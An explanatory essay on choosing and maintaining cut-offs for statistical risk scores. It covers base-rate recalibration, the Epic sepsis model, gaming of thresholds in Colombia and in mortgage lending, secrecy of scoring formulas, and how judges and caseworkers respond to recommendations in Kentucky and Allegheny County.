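Suppose the benefits office's classifier was calibrated when 10% of claims misstated income, and the rate then falls to 2%. Misstated claims look the same as before and so do correct ones, but fewer claims are misstated. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction. It is easiest to write in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

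corrected odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

A score of 0.2 has odds of 1/4. The office should multiply those odds by 9/49, or about 0.18, because the base-rate odds have fallen from 1/9 to 1/49. The corrected odds are about 0.046, or a probability of about 4.4%.

The office chose a threshold of 0.2 because it considered a missed claim four times as bad as a wrong flag. Among claims scored 0.2, it now makes about 22 wrong flags for each misstated claim it finds, although nobody chose that ratio. It can restore the four-to-one ratio by correcting every score and keeping the threshold at 0.2, or by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to about 0.58, and both changes flag the same claims.

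The ROC curve does not show the problem, because the office still catches 80% of misstated claims and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. But out of 1,000 claims it now flags 16 misstated and 98 correct ones, so its precision has dropped from 47% to 14%. If a wrong flag counts as one unit of loss and a miss as four, the threshold that was once the best available now leads to a loss of 114 units, compared with 80 if the office paid every claim without checking.

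A rising base rate causes the opposite problem. If it doubled from 10% to 20%, a score of 0.2 would mean a probability of 36%, and the office would pay claims that it should check.

### What should the office hold constant?

The table shows several ways the office could respond to the fall from 10% to 2%, with the results per 1,000 claims. Where necessary, the results use straight lines between the known points on the ROC curve.

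| Held constant | Threshold on the old scores | Misstated, flagged | Correct, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | 0.2 | 16 of 20 | 98 | 14% |
| Number of flags (170) | between 0.1 and 0.2 | about 18 of 20 | about 152 | 10% |
| Precision | above 0.5 | fewer than 9 of 20 | about 10 at most | 47% |
| Exchange rate between errors | 0.58 | at most 9 of 20 | at most 20 | at least 31% |

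An office that always fills its 170 investigation places gets the results in the second row automatically. It investigates 54 more people with correct claims than it would with an unchanged threshold, and finds about two more misstated claims. Holding precision constant protects claimants and keeps investigators' work worthwhile, but the office then misses more than half of the misstated claims.

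I think it is usually right to preserve the exchange rate, because that is the only row that keeps the original judgment about harm. But sensitivity then falls from 80% to 45% or less, and a minister who has promised to catch most misstated claims may not accept that as a technical adjustment.

### Finding out what has changed

The office can estimate the new base rate before it investigates anything. If sensitivity and the false positive rate are unchanged, then

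base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With 11.4% of claims flagged, this gives (11.4 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 2%. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses all the scores instead of only the number of flags. It corrects the scores using a provisional base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate barely changes.

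They tested their method on artificial data, with a classifier trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, their method estimated 14.7% and the older one 18.1%. Correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true base rate. Their statistical test for a change in the base rate detected this change in all ten runs and raised no false alarms in ten runs without a change.

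These methods assume that each class still looks the same, and small departures can matter. If the office's false positive rate had risen from 10% to 11%, the formula would estimate the base rate at 3.4% instead of 2%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that such corrections may fail when the features within each class change as well.

The base rate can also fall without making the scores wrong. For example, fewer people with several jobs might be claiming, while the risk for each kind of claimant stays the same. The classifier already takes the number of jobs into account, so adjusting its scores for the lower base rate would introduce an error.

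The office can distinguish these cases by investigating claims that score just above 0.2. Out of 50 such claims, about ten should be misstated if the scores are still right, and about two if the odds correction applies. Any other result suggests that the office needs to look at the model itself.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all patients. It caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its precision). Its AUC was 0.63, compared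 with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

Epic said the analysis ignored the tuning that should come before real use, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The company also said the threshold was relatively low and better suited to a rapid response team than to ward doctors and nurses. But Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and a different one would not have fixed the model, because it ranked patients too poorly. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model was already missing 67% of sepsis cases and would have missed more.

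Covid-19 changed who was in hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case, keeping the threshold at 6. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

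Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations help explain the higher share but not the higher total, since they wouldn't have added alerts. The study didn't measure accuracy. There may have been more sepsis, or Covid patients may have merely resembled sepsis patients. In the second case, the odds correction would not have helped. Hospitals had designed many responses to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment.

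Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis that didn't exist when Epic built the first version. Hospitals can also fine-tune the new model on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each fine-tuned the model. For each health system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

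| Health system | Sepsis rate | Score for 60% sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere, but a hospital can't safely use another hospital's threshold. If Michigan used MetroHealth's 35, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Differences in the base rate can't explain the table, because they wouldn't change the AUC, and MetroHealth has higher precision than Michigan with less than half its sepsis rate. Separate fine-tuning may explain some of the variation. Wong and colleagues also think the model is better at spotting infections that patients arrive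 with than those they develop in hospital, which are more complicated.

A population can also change within one hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation before each health system chooses its own. The false positive rate was 0.8% for patients under 34 and 32% for patients over 69. Precision was 23% in the younger group and only 14% in the older group, even though sepsis was ten times as common among the older patients. If these hospitals' patients grew older, alerts at the same threshold would become less reliable even as sepsis became more common.

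Researchers disagree about how to handle the false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and estimate that an eight-hour pause would substantially reduce their number. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated such a pause, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that the pause after an early false alarm blocks later alerts, when sepsis is closer. A hospital should therefore test its silencing rule together with its threshold.

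As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. Neither 2026 study was designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

### Ageing risk tools in criminal justice

Courts and prisons can also keep using risk scores after the conditions in which developers built them have changed. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Logan Koepke and David Robinson called the resulting scores "zombie predictions". They were writing about American bail reform, which introduced measures such as text messages reminding defendants of court dates. If the reforms work, a tool trained on earlier records will overstate the risk.

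Suppose reminders cut everyone's chance of missing court by a quarter. A defendant whom the tool scores at 20% now has a 15% chance, but a judge who uses a cut-off of 20% still treats her as high risk because the score doesn't account for the reminders.

Regular revision can prevent this, though it has effects of its own. Under the First Step Act of 2018, the US Justice Department scores federal prisoners with PATTERN, a tool that estimates their risk of reoffending and sorts them into four levels from minimum to high. Prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in programmes. Those at minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison earlier, while those at medium or high risk generally need a warden's approval. The boundary between low and medium therefore matters most for early release.

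The law requires the department to review the tool every year. The December 2021 review produced version 1.3, with new weights for each item and new risk categories. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. New cut points took effect only five months later, on 7 May 2022, according to score sheets from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers.

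On one scale in those sheets, 38 points counts as low risk and 39 as medium. Moving such a boundary by a point or two can make some prisoners eligible to use their credits, or make others ineligible, without any change in their behaviour. The reported AUCs can't show whether the new boundaries are better. To judge the change, outsiders need to know how many people crossed each boundary and how often people with those scores reoffend.

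### Who may recalibrate, and when?

A yearly review like PATTERN's is predictable, but it would have been far too slow for the hospitals in spring 2020. Alert volume is a faster trigger because staff notice a change within days, but it doesn't show whether the extra alerts are right. Staff can find that out by checking outcomes near the threshold, which takes longer. An organisation can pause or investigate when volume jumps, then wait for outcomes before settling on a new threshold.

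It also has to decide who approves the change. It could reasonably let data scientists correct the scores when an agreed check fails, but leave any change in the exchange rate to the manager who chose it. In the benefits example, however, correcting the scores alone would cut sensitivity almost in half, so the manager should see the expected numbers of flags and missed cases before either kind of change goes live.

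The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its initial application, then make the planned changes without applying again. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the FDA's current guidance, from August 2025, explains what a plan must contain and which changes still need a new submission.

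A manufacturer might, for example, propose to raise an alert threshold within stated limits if precision fell below a certain level, and describe how it would test the new setting. The trigger and the approval would then be in place before anyone was under pressure. But such plans can't cover unforeseen changes, such as a new disease. They also cover only changes the manufacturer makes, so a hospital that chooses its own alert score needs its own procedure.

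American bank regulators leave much more to the bank. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk and withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new guidance, which covers testing, monitoring, and clear roles and responsibilities. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

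The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A credit score is clearly a model, but a rule that only flags cash deposits above a set amount may not be. The regulators also say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. A badly chosen threshold can still break other laws, as U.S. Bank's cap on money-laundering alerts did, but banks largely decide who may move a cut-off and what evidence they need.

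## How do people and institutions respond to a known cut-off?

A threshold can also change the population it is applied to. Suppose claimants learn that the benefits office holds payments at scores of 0.2 or above, and that leaving an optional question blank lowers the score slightly. A claimant who would have scored 0.21 can get her money on time by skipping the question, although her claim is as likely to be wrong as before. If enough people do this, claims pile up just below 0.2 and thin out just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

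Counting the cases just above and below a cut-off can reveal that people are responding to it. Over ten weeks, an office with a cut-off of 0.20 might normally receive about 60 claims that score between 0.19 and 0.20 and another 60 between 0.20 and 0.21. If the counts become 90 and 30, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The economist Justin McCrary developed this comparison into a formal density test in 2008. An analyst sorts the cases into narrow bands of score, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the cut-off, and measures the gap between the two curves at the cut-off. A gap much larger than its margin of error suggests that someone is treating the two sides differently or moving cases across the cut-off, but the test can't show which is happening or who is responsible.

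### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using facts about their housing, utilities, education, income and household members. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipal staff did the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

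Before 1998 the scores showed no clear jump at 47. Local politicians instead held more interviews before mayoral elections, when many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew in later years.

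Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded scores, so officials had rarely just typed in a lower total, and the false information was probably in the answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all were recorded with the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and all scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. A density test at 47 would have missed the 45,000 because their scores were so far below the cut-off.

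A recession in 1999 made more people poor, and municipalities may have become better at finding poor families. Neither would explain a drop exactly at 47, and household surveys that gave nobody a reason to cheat showed no such drop. The drop was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which fits the idea that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, which cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that some of them may have needed the help. If so, the formula had wrongly excluded them, and the cheating corrected some of its errors.

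### The credit score of 620

American mortgage lenders use the FICO score to measure how likely a borrower is to miss payments; a higher score means lower risk. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) examined more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. It found that lenders made about twice as many low-documentation loans (those requiring little or no proof of income) just above the cut-off of 620 as just below it, although the scores of the whole population show no jump there.

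Loans bunched at the credit score cut-off of 620, even though borrowers' scores did not bunch there. Borrowers would have found it hard to aim for 620, since improving a score usually takes three to six months. Lenders were treating people on the two sides of the cut-off differently.

Loans just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on an average of about 5%, although they should have been very slightly safer. Keys and colleagues attributed this to securitisation, in which lenders sell loans to be bundled into securities for investors. They argued that investors bought loans more readily above 620, so lenders had less reason to check those borrowers carefully. When laws in Georgia and New Jersey made securitisation harder, the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank, and it returned after the states relaxed the laws.

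Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, agree that lenders checked less carefully above 620 but trace this to the lenders' own rules. In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, told lenders to do a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one from 620 to 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. The other company, Fannie Mae, issued similar rules, and both built the cut-offs into software that most lenders used.

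A cut-off of this kind makes the default rate jump even if lenders keep every loan. Suppose a detailed check costs 1% of the loan and exposes a fifth of the borrowers who would default, and each default loses the whole loan. The check then pays for itself only when the risk of default is at least 5%. Lenders check borrowers just on the risky side of that line and reject some future defaulters, so about 4% of the loans they make there default. They don't check borrowers just on the safe side, where 5% of loans default.

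The two explanations differ on whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above 620. Keys and colleagues couldn't test this with their main data, which covered only loans that lenders had sold. Bubb and Kaufman's data also included loans that lenders had kept. Among loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%, but the share sold fell by 0.6 points. Among larger loans, the share sold rose by 2 points, which could be a result of the lighter checks rather than their cause.

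Keys and colleagues replied that loans sold to the two companies and loans sold to private investors belong to separate markets, and that combining them hides the effect. But both kinds of buyer had owned 18% of the smaller loans at some point. Bubb and Kaufman also found that the Georgia and New Jersey laws restricted risky lending directly and had no effect on the share of loans sold. Their explanation of the jump at 620 is more convincing, though it doesn't show that securitisation was harmless elsewhere in the market. Either way, the two companies had drawn the line to direct attention to risky borrowers, and it led lenders to look less closely at borrowers just above it, who were almost identical to those just below.

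### Rules that expect a response

Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues gave the problem a standard mathematical form in *Strategic Classification* (2016). In their model, the designer first publishes a rule, knowing that people will then change the facts it uses if the gain outweighs the effort or expense.

Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose true score is at least 620. A loan is worth €200 to an applicant, and she can raise her score through cosmetic changes that cost €20 a point and do nothing for her ability to repay. If the cut-off is 620, applicants with true scores between 610 and 620 will pay to reach it. The lender can keep them out by raising the cut-off to 630, but then an applicant with a true score of 622 has to spend €160 on cosmetic changes, even though she already met the lender's standard. Another applicant with the same true score, but for whom each point costs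 €40, would pay for at most five points, so she is refused.

All the changes in this example are manipulation, which changes the score but not the condition it is meant to measure, whereas improvement changes both. A borrower who pays off a debt may raise her score and become more likely to repay. If the benefits office announced that it compares every form with payroll records, some claimants would check their payslips before applying, and fewer claims would misstate income.

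*Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) models people who choose whether to comply. A person complies if the cost is no more than the stakes multiplied by how much complying improves her chance of a good result. For the benefits office, that improvement is Youden's index (sensitivity minus the false positive rate), so the index measures a claimant's incentive to be honest.

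| Threshold | Chance of a flag if misstated | Chance of a flag if correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 18% | 74 points |
| 0.2 | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| 0.5 | 45% | 2% | 43 points |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 gives claimants a much stronger reason to report correctly. Lowering it again to 0.1 adds little, because honest claimants also get flagged more often. An office that wants to deter false claims therefore has a reason to avoid flagging honest claimants, even if it doesn't care about them.

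### When is a threshold still the best rule?

If behaviour stays fixed and higher scores mean a higher chance of compliance, the most accurate rule rewards everyone above some score. Penn proved that when people adjust their behaviour to the rule, the most accurate rule still has a single cut-off, but it may reward the people below it. In her example, the most accurate ordinary threshold classifies 78.7% of people correctly, and 81% comply. The most accurate reversed threshold classifies 80.1% correctly, but only 13% comply.

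The reversed rule is more accurate because it makes people easier to classify. It refuses almost everyone, and since hardly anyone now complies, most refusals are correct. A program that never flags a launderer scores well on accuracy for a similar reason, but the reversed rule also causes the bad behaviour it correctly identifies. No sensible agency would adopt it on purpose, but a system that repeatedly adjusts its own rule to maximise accuracy is more likely to arrive at it.

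Penn and Patty (2025) show in *Classification in Equilibrium* that the choice of goal can prevent a reversed rule that discourages compliance from being the best option. For example, such a rule is never best for a designer who requires a minimum precision. A single cut-off also remains the best rule when there is a limit on how many people can get the good result.

If people can cheat by partly imitating compliance, the best rule may need two cut-offs and reward only the scores between them or only the scores outside them. For example, if most cheaters score just above the line, it can be worth refusing that band while accepting people who score higher. This would be hard to explain to an honest person who scored in the band. The results also assume that the designer knows how much effort or money compliance and cheating take across the population, which few organisations know.

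### Measuring the cost of disclosure in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that measured how hard it is to change different phone habits. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, much as digital lenders do to score borrowers. The researchers then paid people to change particular habits, such as making more calls in a week. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Simple averages were easier to change than complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied.

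The researchers then built standard rules to guess characteristics such as income, and alternative rules that gave less weight to habits people could easily fake. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners, and the researchers told some of them how the rule worked. Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by about 23% on average, but that of the rules designed to allow for manipulation by only about 8%.

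The experiment suggests that an organisation can publish a whole formula with modest losses if it prepares for how people will respond. But a small prize for fooling an app tempts people less than a loan or a year of health insurance, and participants had little time to share tricks. The rules also produced a sliding estimate rather than a single cut-off, so the results don't show how much bunching a published threshold would cause.

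### Must a cut-off be secret?

Governments often argue that publishing a rule would help people evade it. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine official databases and flag people for possible benefit and tax fraud. It refused to disclose the system's risk model or indicators, even to the court hearing a challenge to SyRI, saying that citizens might adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because nobody could check how the system worked.

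The argument conflates three kinds of information: the features a rule uses, the weight it gives each of them, and the threshold. The threshold alone is usually of little use to a cheat. A claimant who learns that the cut-off is 0.2 can't use it unless she knows how to change her score. American borrowers can easily find out about the credit score cut-off of 620, yet the distribution of scores across the population shows no jump there. In Colombia, the bunching appeared when officials got the formula, although people were also learning around then that they needed a score of 47 or less.

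Knowing the threshold is enough to evade a rule that uses one quantity people control. If a bank raises an alert whenever a customer deposits more than a set amount of cash, a launderer who knows the amount can split his deposits to stay below it. The bank therefore has good reason to keep the figure confidential. Even so, a launderer who can tell which deposits raise an alert can find a limit anywhere between €0 and €10,000 to within €100 in about seven attempts, by halving the range each time. Spammers can test a filter in much the same way, and far more easily. Secrecy works best against people who can try only once, who are usually the least dangerous.

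Hiding the features protects a rule only if people can change them. Rotterdam's welfare model used age and gender, which recipients could not have changed to avoid an investigation. Features are also hard to hide when the organisation has to ask about them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, even though they had not been shown a formula. The weights are the part most worth protecting, because a cheat who knows them can see which changes will matter most.

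Colombia gave its formula to the officials who entered the data but not to the public, and those officials had the means and the motive to misuse it. Camacho and Conover found suggestive evidence of less cheating where newspapers sold more copies and community organisations were more numerous, although the differences were small. Giving a formula to local politicians but not to the public may be worse than publishing it, because the people who could expose the cheating don't know what to look for.

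From 2003, Colombia kept the formula for its second census secret, but a later study still found individuals manipulating their scores. Secrecy didn't stop the manipulation, though it may have reduced it.

Keeping a rule secret also makes its mistakes harder to correct. If claimants in Michigan had known how MiDAS averaged their wages, they could have pointed out that they had been out of work for part of the quarter. An office that hides its rule loses those corrections, along with the honest improvements people would make if they knew what it checks. Even if the law lets it withhold more, the benefits office could safely publish its error rates and the records it compares, and keep only the exact weights secret.

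### Random checks, gradual penalties and new rules

Random checks give people a reason to be honest on both sides of the threshold, but they need to be frequent or carry heavy penalties. Suppose a claimant can misstate her income and be sure of staying below the threshold of 0.2. If the office catches her, she repays what she gained and pays a penalty of four times that amount, as in Michigan. The office would have to check at least one in five unflagged claims to make cheating unprofitable, or 166 of the 830 it receives each week. With only 20 random checks a week, the penalty would have to be about 40 times the gain, which would be far too harsh for anyone who had made an honest mistake. A small random sample is therefore much better at revealing manipulation than at deterring it. The office could get more from the same 20 checks by moving some of them to claims just below the threshold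 whenever a density test shows bunching.

Mortgage buyers have a cheaper version of this remedy. A contract can require the lender to keep a random share of the loans, so the lender bears some of the losses and doesn't know in advance which loans it will keep.

Gradual penalties reduce what anyone gains by crossing the line. If a benefit worth €200 a month stops above a score of 47, a family at 48 gains €200 a month by lowering its score one point. If the benefit instead falls in equal steps from €200 at 42 to nothing at 52, one point is worth only €20. More families then have some reason to cheat, but none gains much from a small change. This works for money and for how closely an office examines a claim, but not for a choice such as whether to arrest someone.

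Changing a rule periodically makes old ways of gaming it less useful. Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain their models as people learn to game them. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this approach could perform poorly and stabilize slowly or never, because each new rule corrected for the last round of manipulation and prompted another. Retraining also depends on quick feedback, and a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers have defaulted. Frequent changes are also hard on honest people, who may lose a benefit they qualified for last year even though nothing in their lives has changed.

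A government can also restrict the people best placed to cheat. Along with its new questionnaire and secret formula, Colombia limited interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. This rule addressed politicians' motive to cheat and would have worked just as well with a published formula.

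## How much of the outcome does the threshold control?

Colombia's poverty cut-off largely determined who qualified for subsidised health insurance, but many thresholds have less control over the outcome. Before anyone sets a cut-off, the designers of a score decide what it predicts, and therefore who ranks near the top. After the score flags someone, an official may ignore the flag, and the consequences for that person may range from a letter to jail.

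### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing these patients. It scored patients on predicted medical costs. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

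Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Although the hospital wanted to find sick patients, the algorithm scored them by predicted cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

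With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, 17.7% of the selected patients were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%. That simulation used knowledge of who was actually ill, which no hospital has in advance. For a more realistic test, they trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% selected by a model that predicted costs, and 26.7% of the top 3% selected by a model that predicted active chronic conditions.

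Changing the prediction target therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients without changing the threshold or the number of places. Moving the threshold on the cost score would have been a poor substitute. Lowering it far enough would have brought the share down towards the figure for all patients, about 12%, and raising it would have denied help to more people.

Optum, the company behind the algorithm, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had nearly 49,000 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers tried a version that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced this excess by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to either show that the algorithm didn't discriminate or stop using it.

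### Kentucky's bail recommendation

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. In 2011 the officer used a checklist to score the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. A pending case added seven points and a past felony conviction only one. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the points.

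In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, so the legislature in effect attached an action to a cut-off of 14. The recommendation was far more lenient than existing practice, since 90% of cases scored below 14 but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice.

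Judges could overrule the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk". In her first study of the law, Megan Stevenson tracked bail and release rates over time and found that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual increase was four points. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

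Albright measured the effect on the judges' own decisions, using about 131,000 cases. She compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with those scoring 14 or more, for whom the law made no recommendation. Relative to that comparison group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80% of cases. Some of the 15 points could therefore come from the level rather than the recommendation. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation. In support of this, lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for defendants charged with minor offences and with no risk factors. These defendants were obviously low risk, so judges learned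 nothing new from hearing the level.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Judges are blamed when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody can see that a detained defendant would have behaved well. After 2011, a judge could point to the legislature. The results fit this account but don't show what the judges were thinking.

Lenient bail rose by 15 points but releases rose by four, because some defendants given lenient bail would have paid their bail and gone home anyway. The cut-off fell far short of fully controlling either outcome. Full compliance would have raised lenient bail by 69 points, so the law achieved about a fifth of that rise, and about a ninth of the possible rise in releases. Near the cut-off, the recommendation changed the bail decision for about six in every 100 defendants it covered. By contrast, if the benefits office holds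 payments automatically, moving its threshold past 100 claims changes the outcome for all 100.

Advice can still matter a great deal. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

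The Kentucky results also weaken Optum's defence that its algorithm's recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used to choose patients. Kentucky's judges considered many other facts too, and the recommendation still influenced them.

### The same recommendation, different judges

Before the law took effect, Black and White defendants in Kentucky received lenient bail at similar rates. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for White defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than White defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

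Most of the difference came from which judges followed the recommendation. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had a ten-point higher share of Black defendants responded to the recommendation about four points less. Albright suggests elected judges may feel the recommendation gives them less political cover in more racially mixed places. An auditor who checked only the tool's error rates by race would have missed this gap, because it arose after the tool scored the defendants.

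Judges may also depart from a score because they disagree with its target. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), a study of sentencing in Virginia, found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A reoffending score doesn't measure how much a person deserves blame. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, also found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool and were divided about whether they should use it.

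### Allegheny County's mandatory investigations

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made its threshold more binding. Since 2016, its child-abuse hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports from 1 to 20 to reflect the chance that the county will remove a child from the home within two years. For scores of about 17 or 18 and above, depending on the version, an investigation is the default and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

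Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of these decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time across the whole range of scores, so this figure isn't the override rate for mandatory investigations. If the tool alone had decided, the investigation rate would have been 20 points higher for Black children than for White children, but staff reduced the gap to nine points. The county correctly objected that it had never let the tool decide alone, but this doesn't affect the finding that staff narrowed the gap.

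A technical fault provided another test when it caused the tool to show some wrong scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff could do this because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. This is encouraging, although Michigan's investigators had largely accepted faulty wage figures.

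Evaluations of the tool have been fairly favourable. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, who evaluated it for the county in 2019, found modest improvements in identifying children who needed help, but no evidence that staff had become more consistent with one another. A later study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan found that racial gaps in removals narrowed after the county introduced the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful. The study's result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, since a tool can improve on earlier practice and still do worse alone than with staff.

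Discretion therefore widened a racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed one in Allegheny, so neither a binding threshold nor an advisory one is always fairer. Allegheny's tool has a further problem because it predicts removals, which the county and the courts decide. If the county removed children from poor families too readily in the past, the tool will rate similar families as high risk, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

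### A letter, a held payment or an arrest

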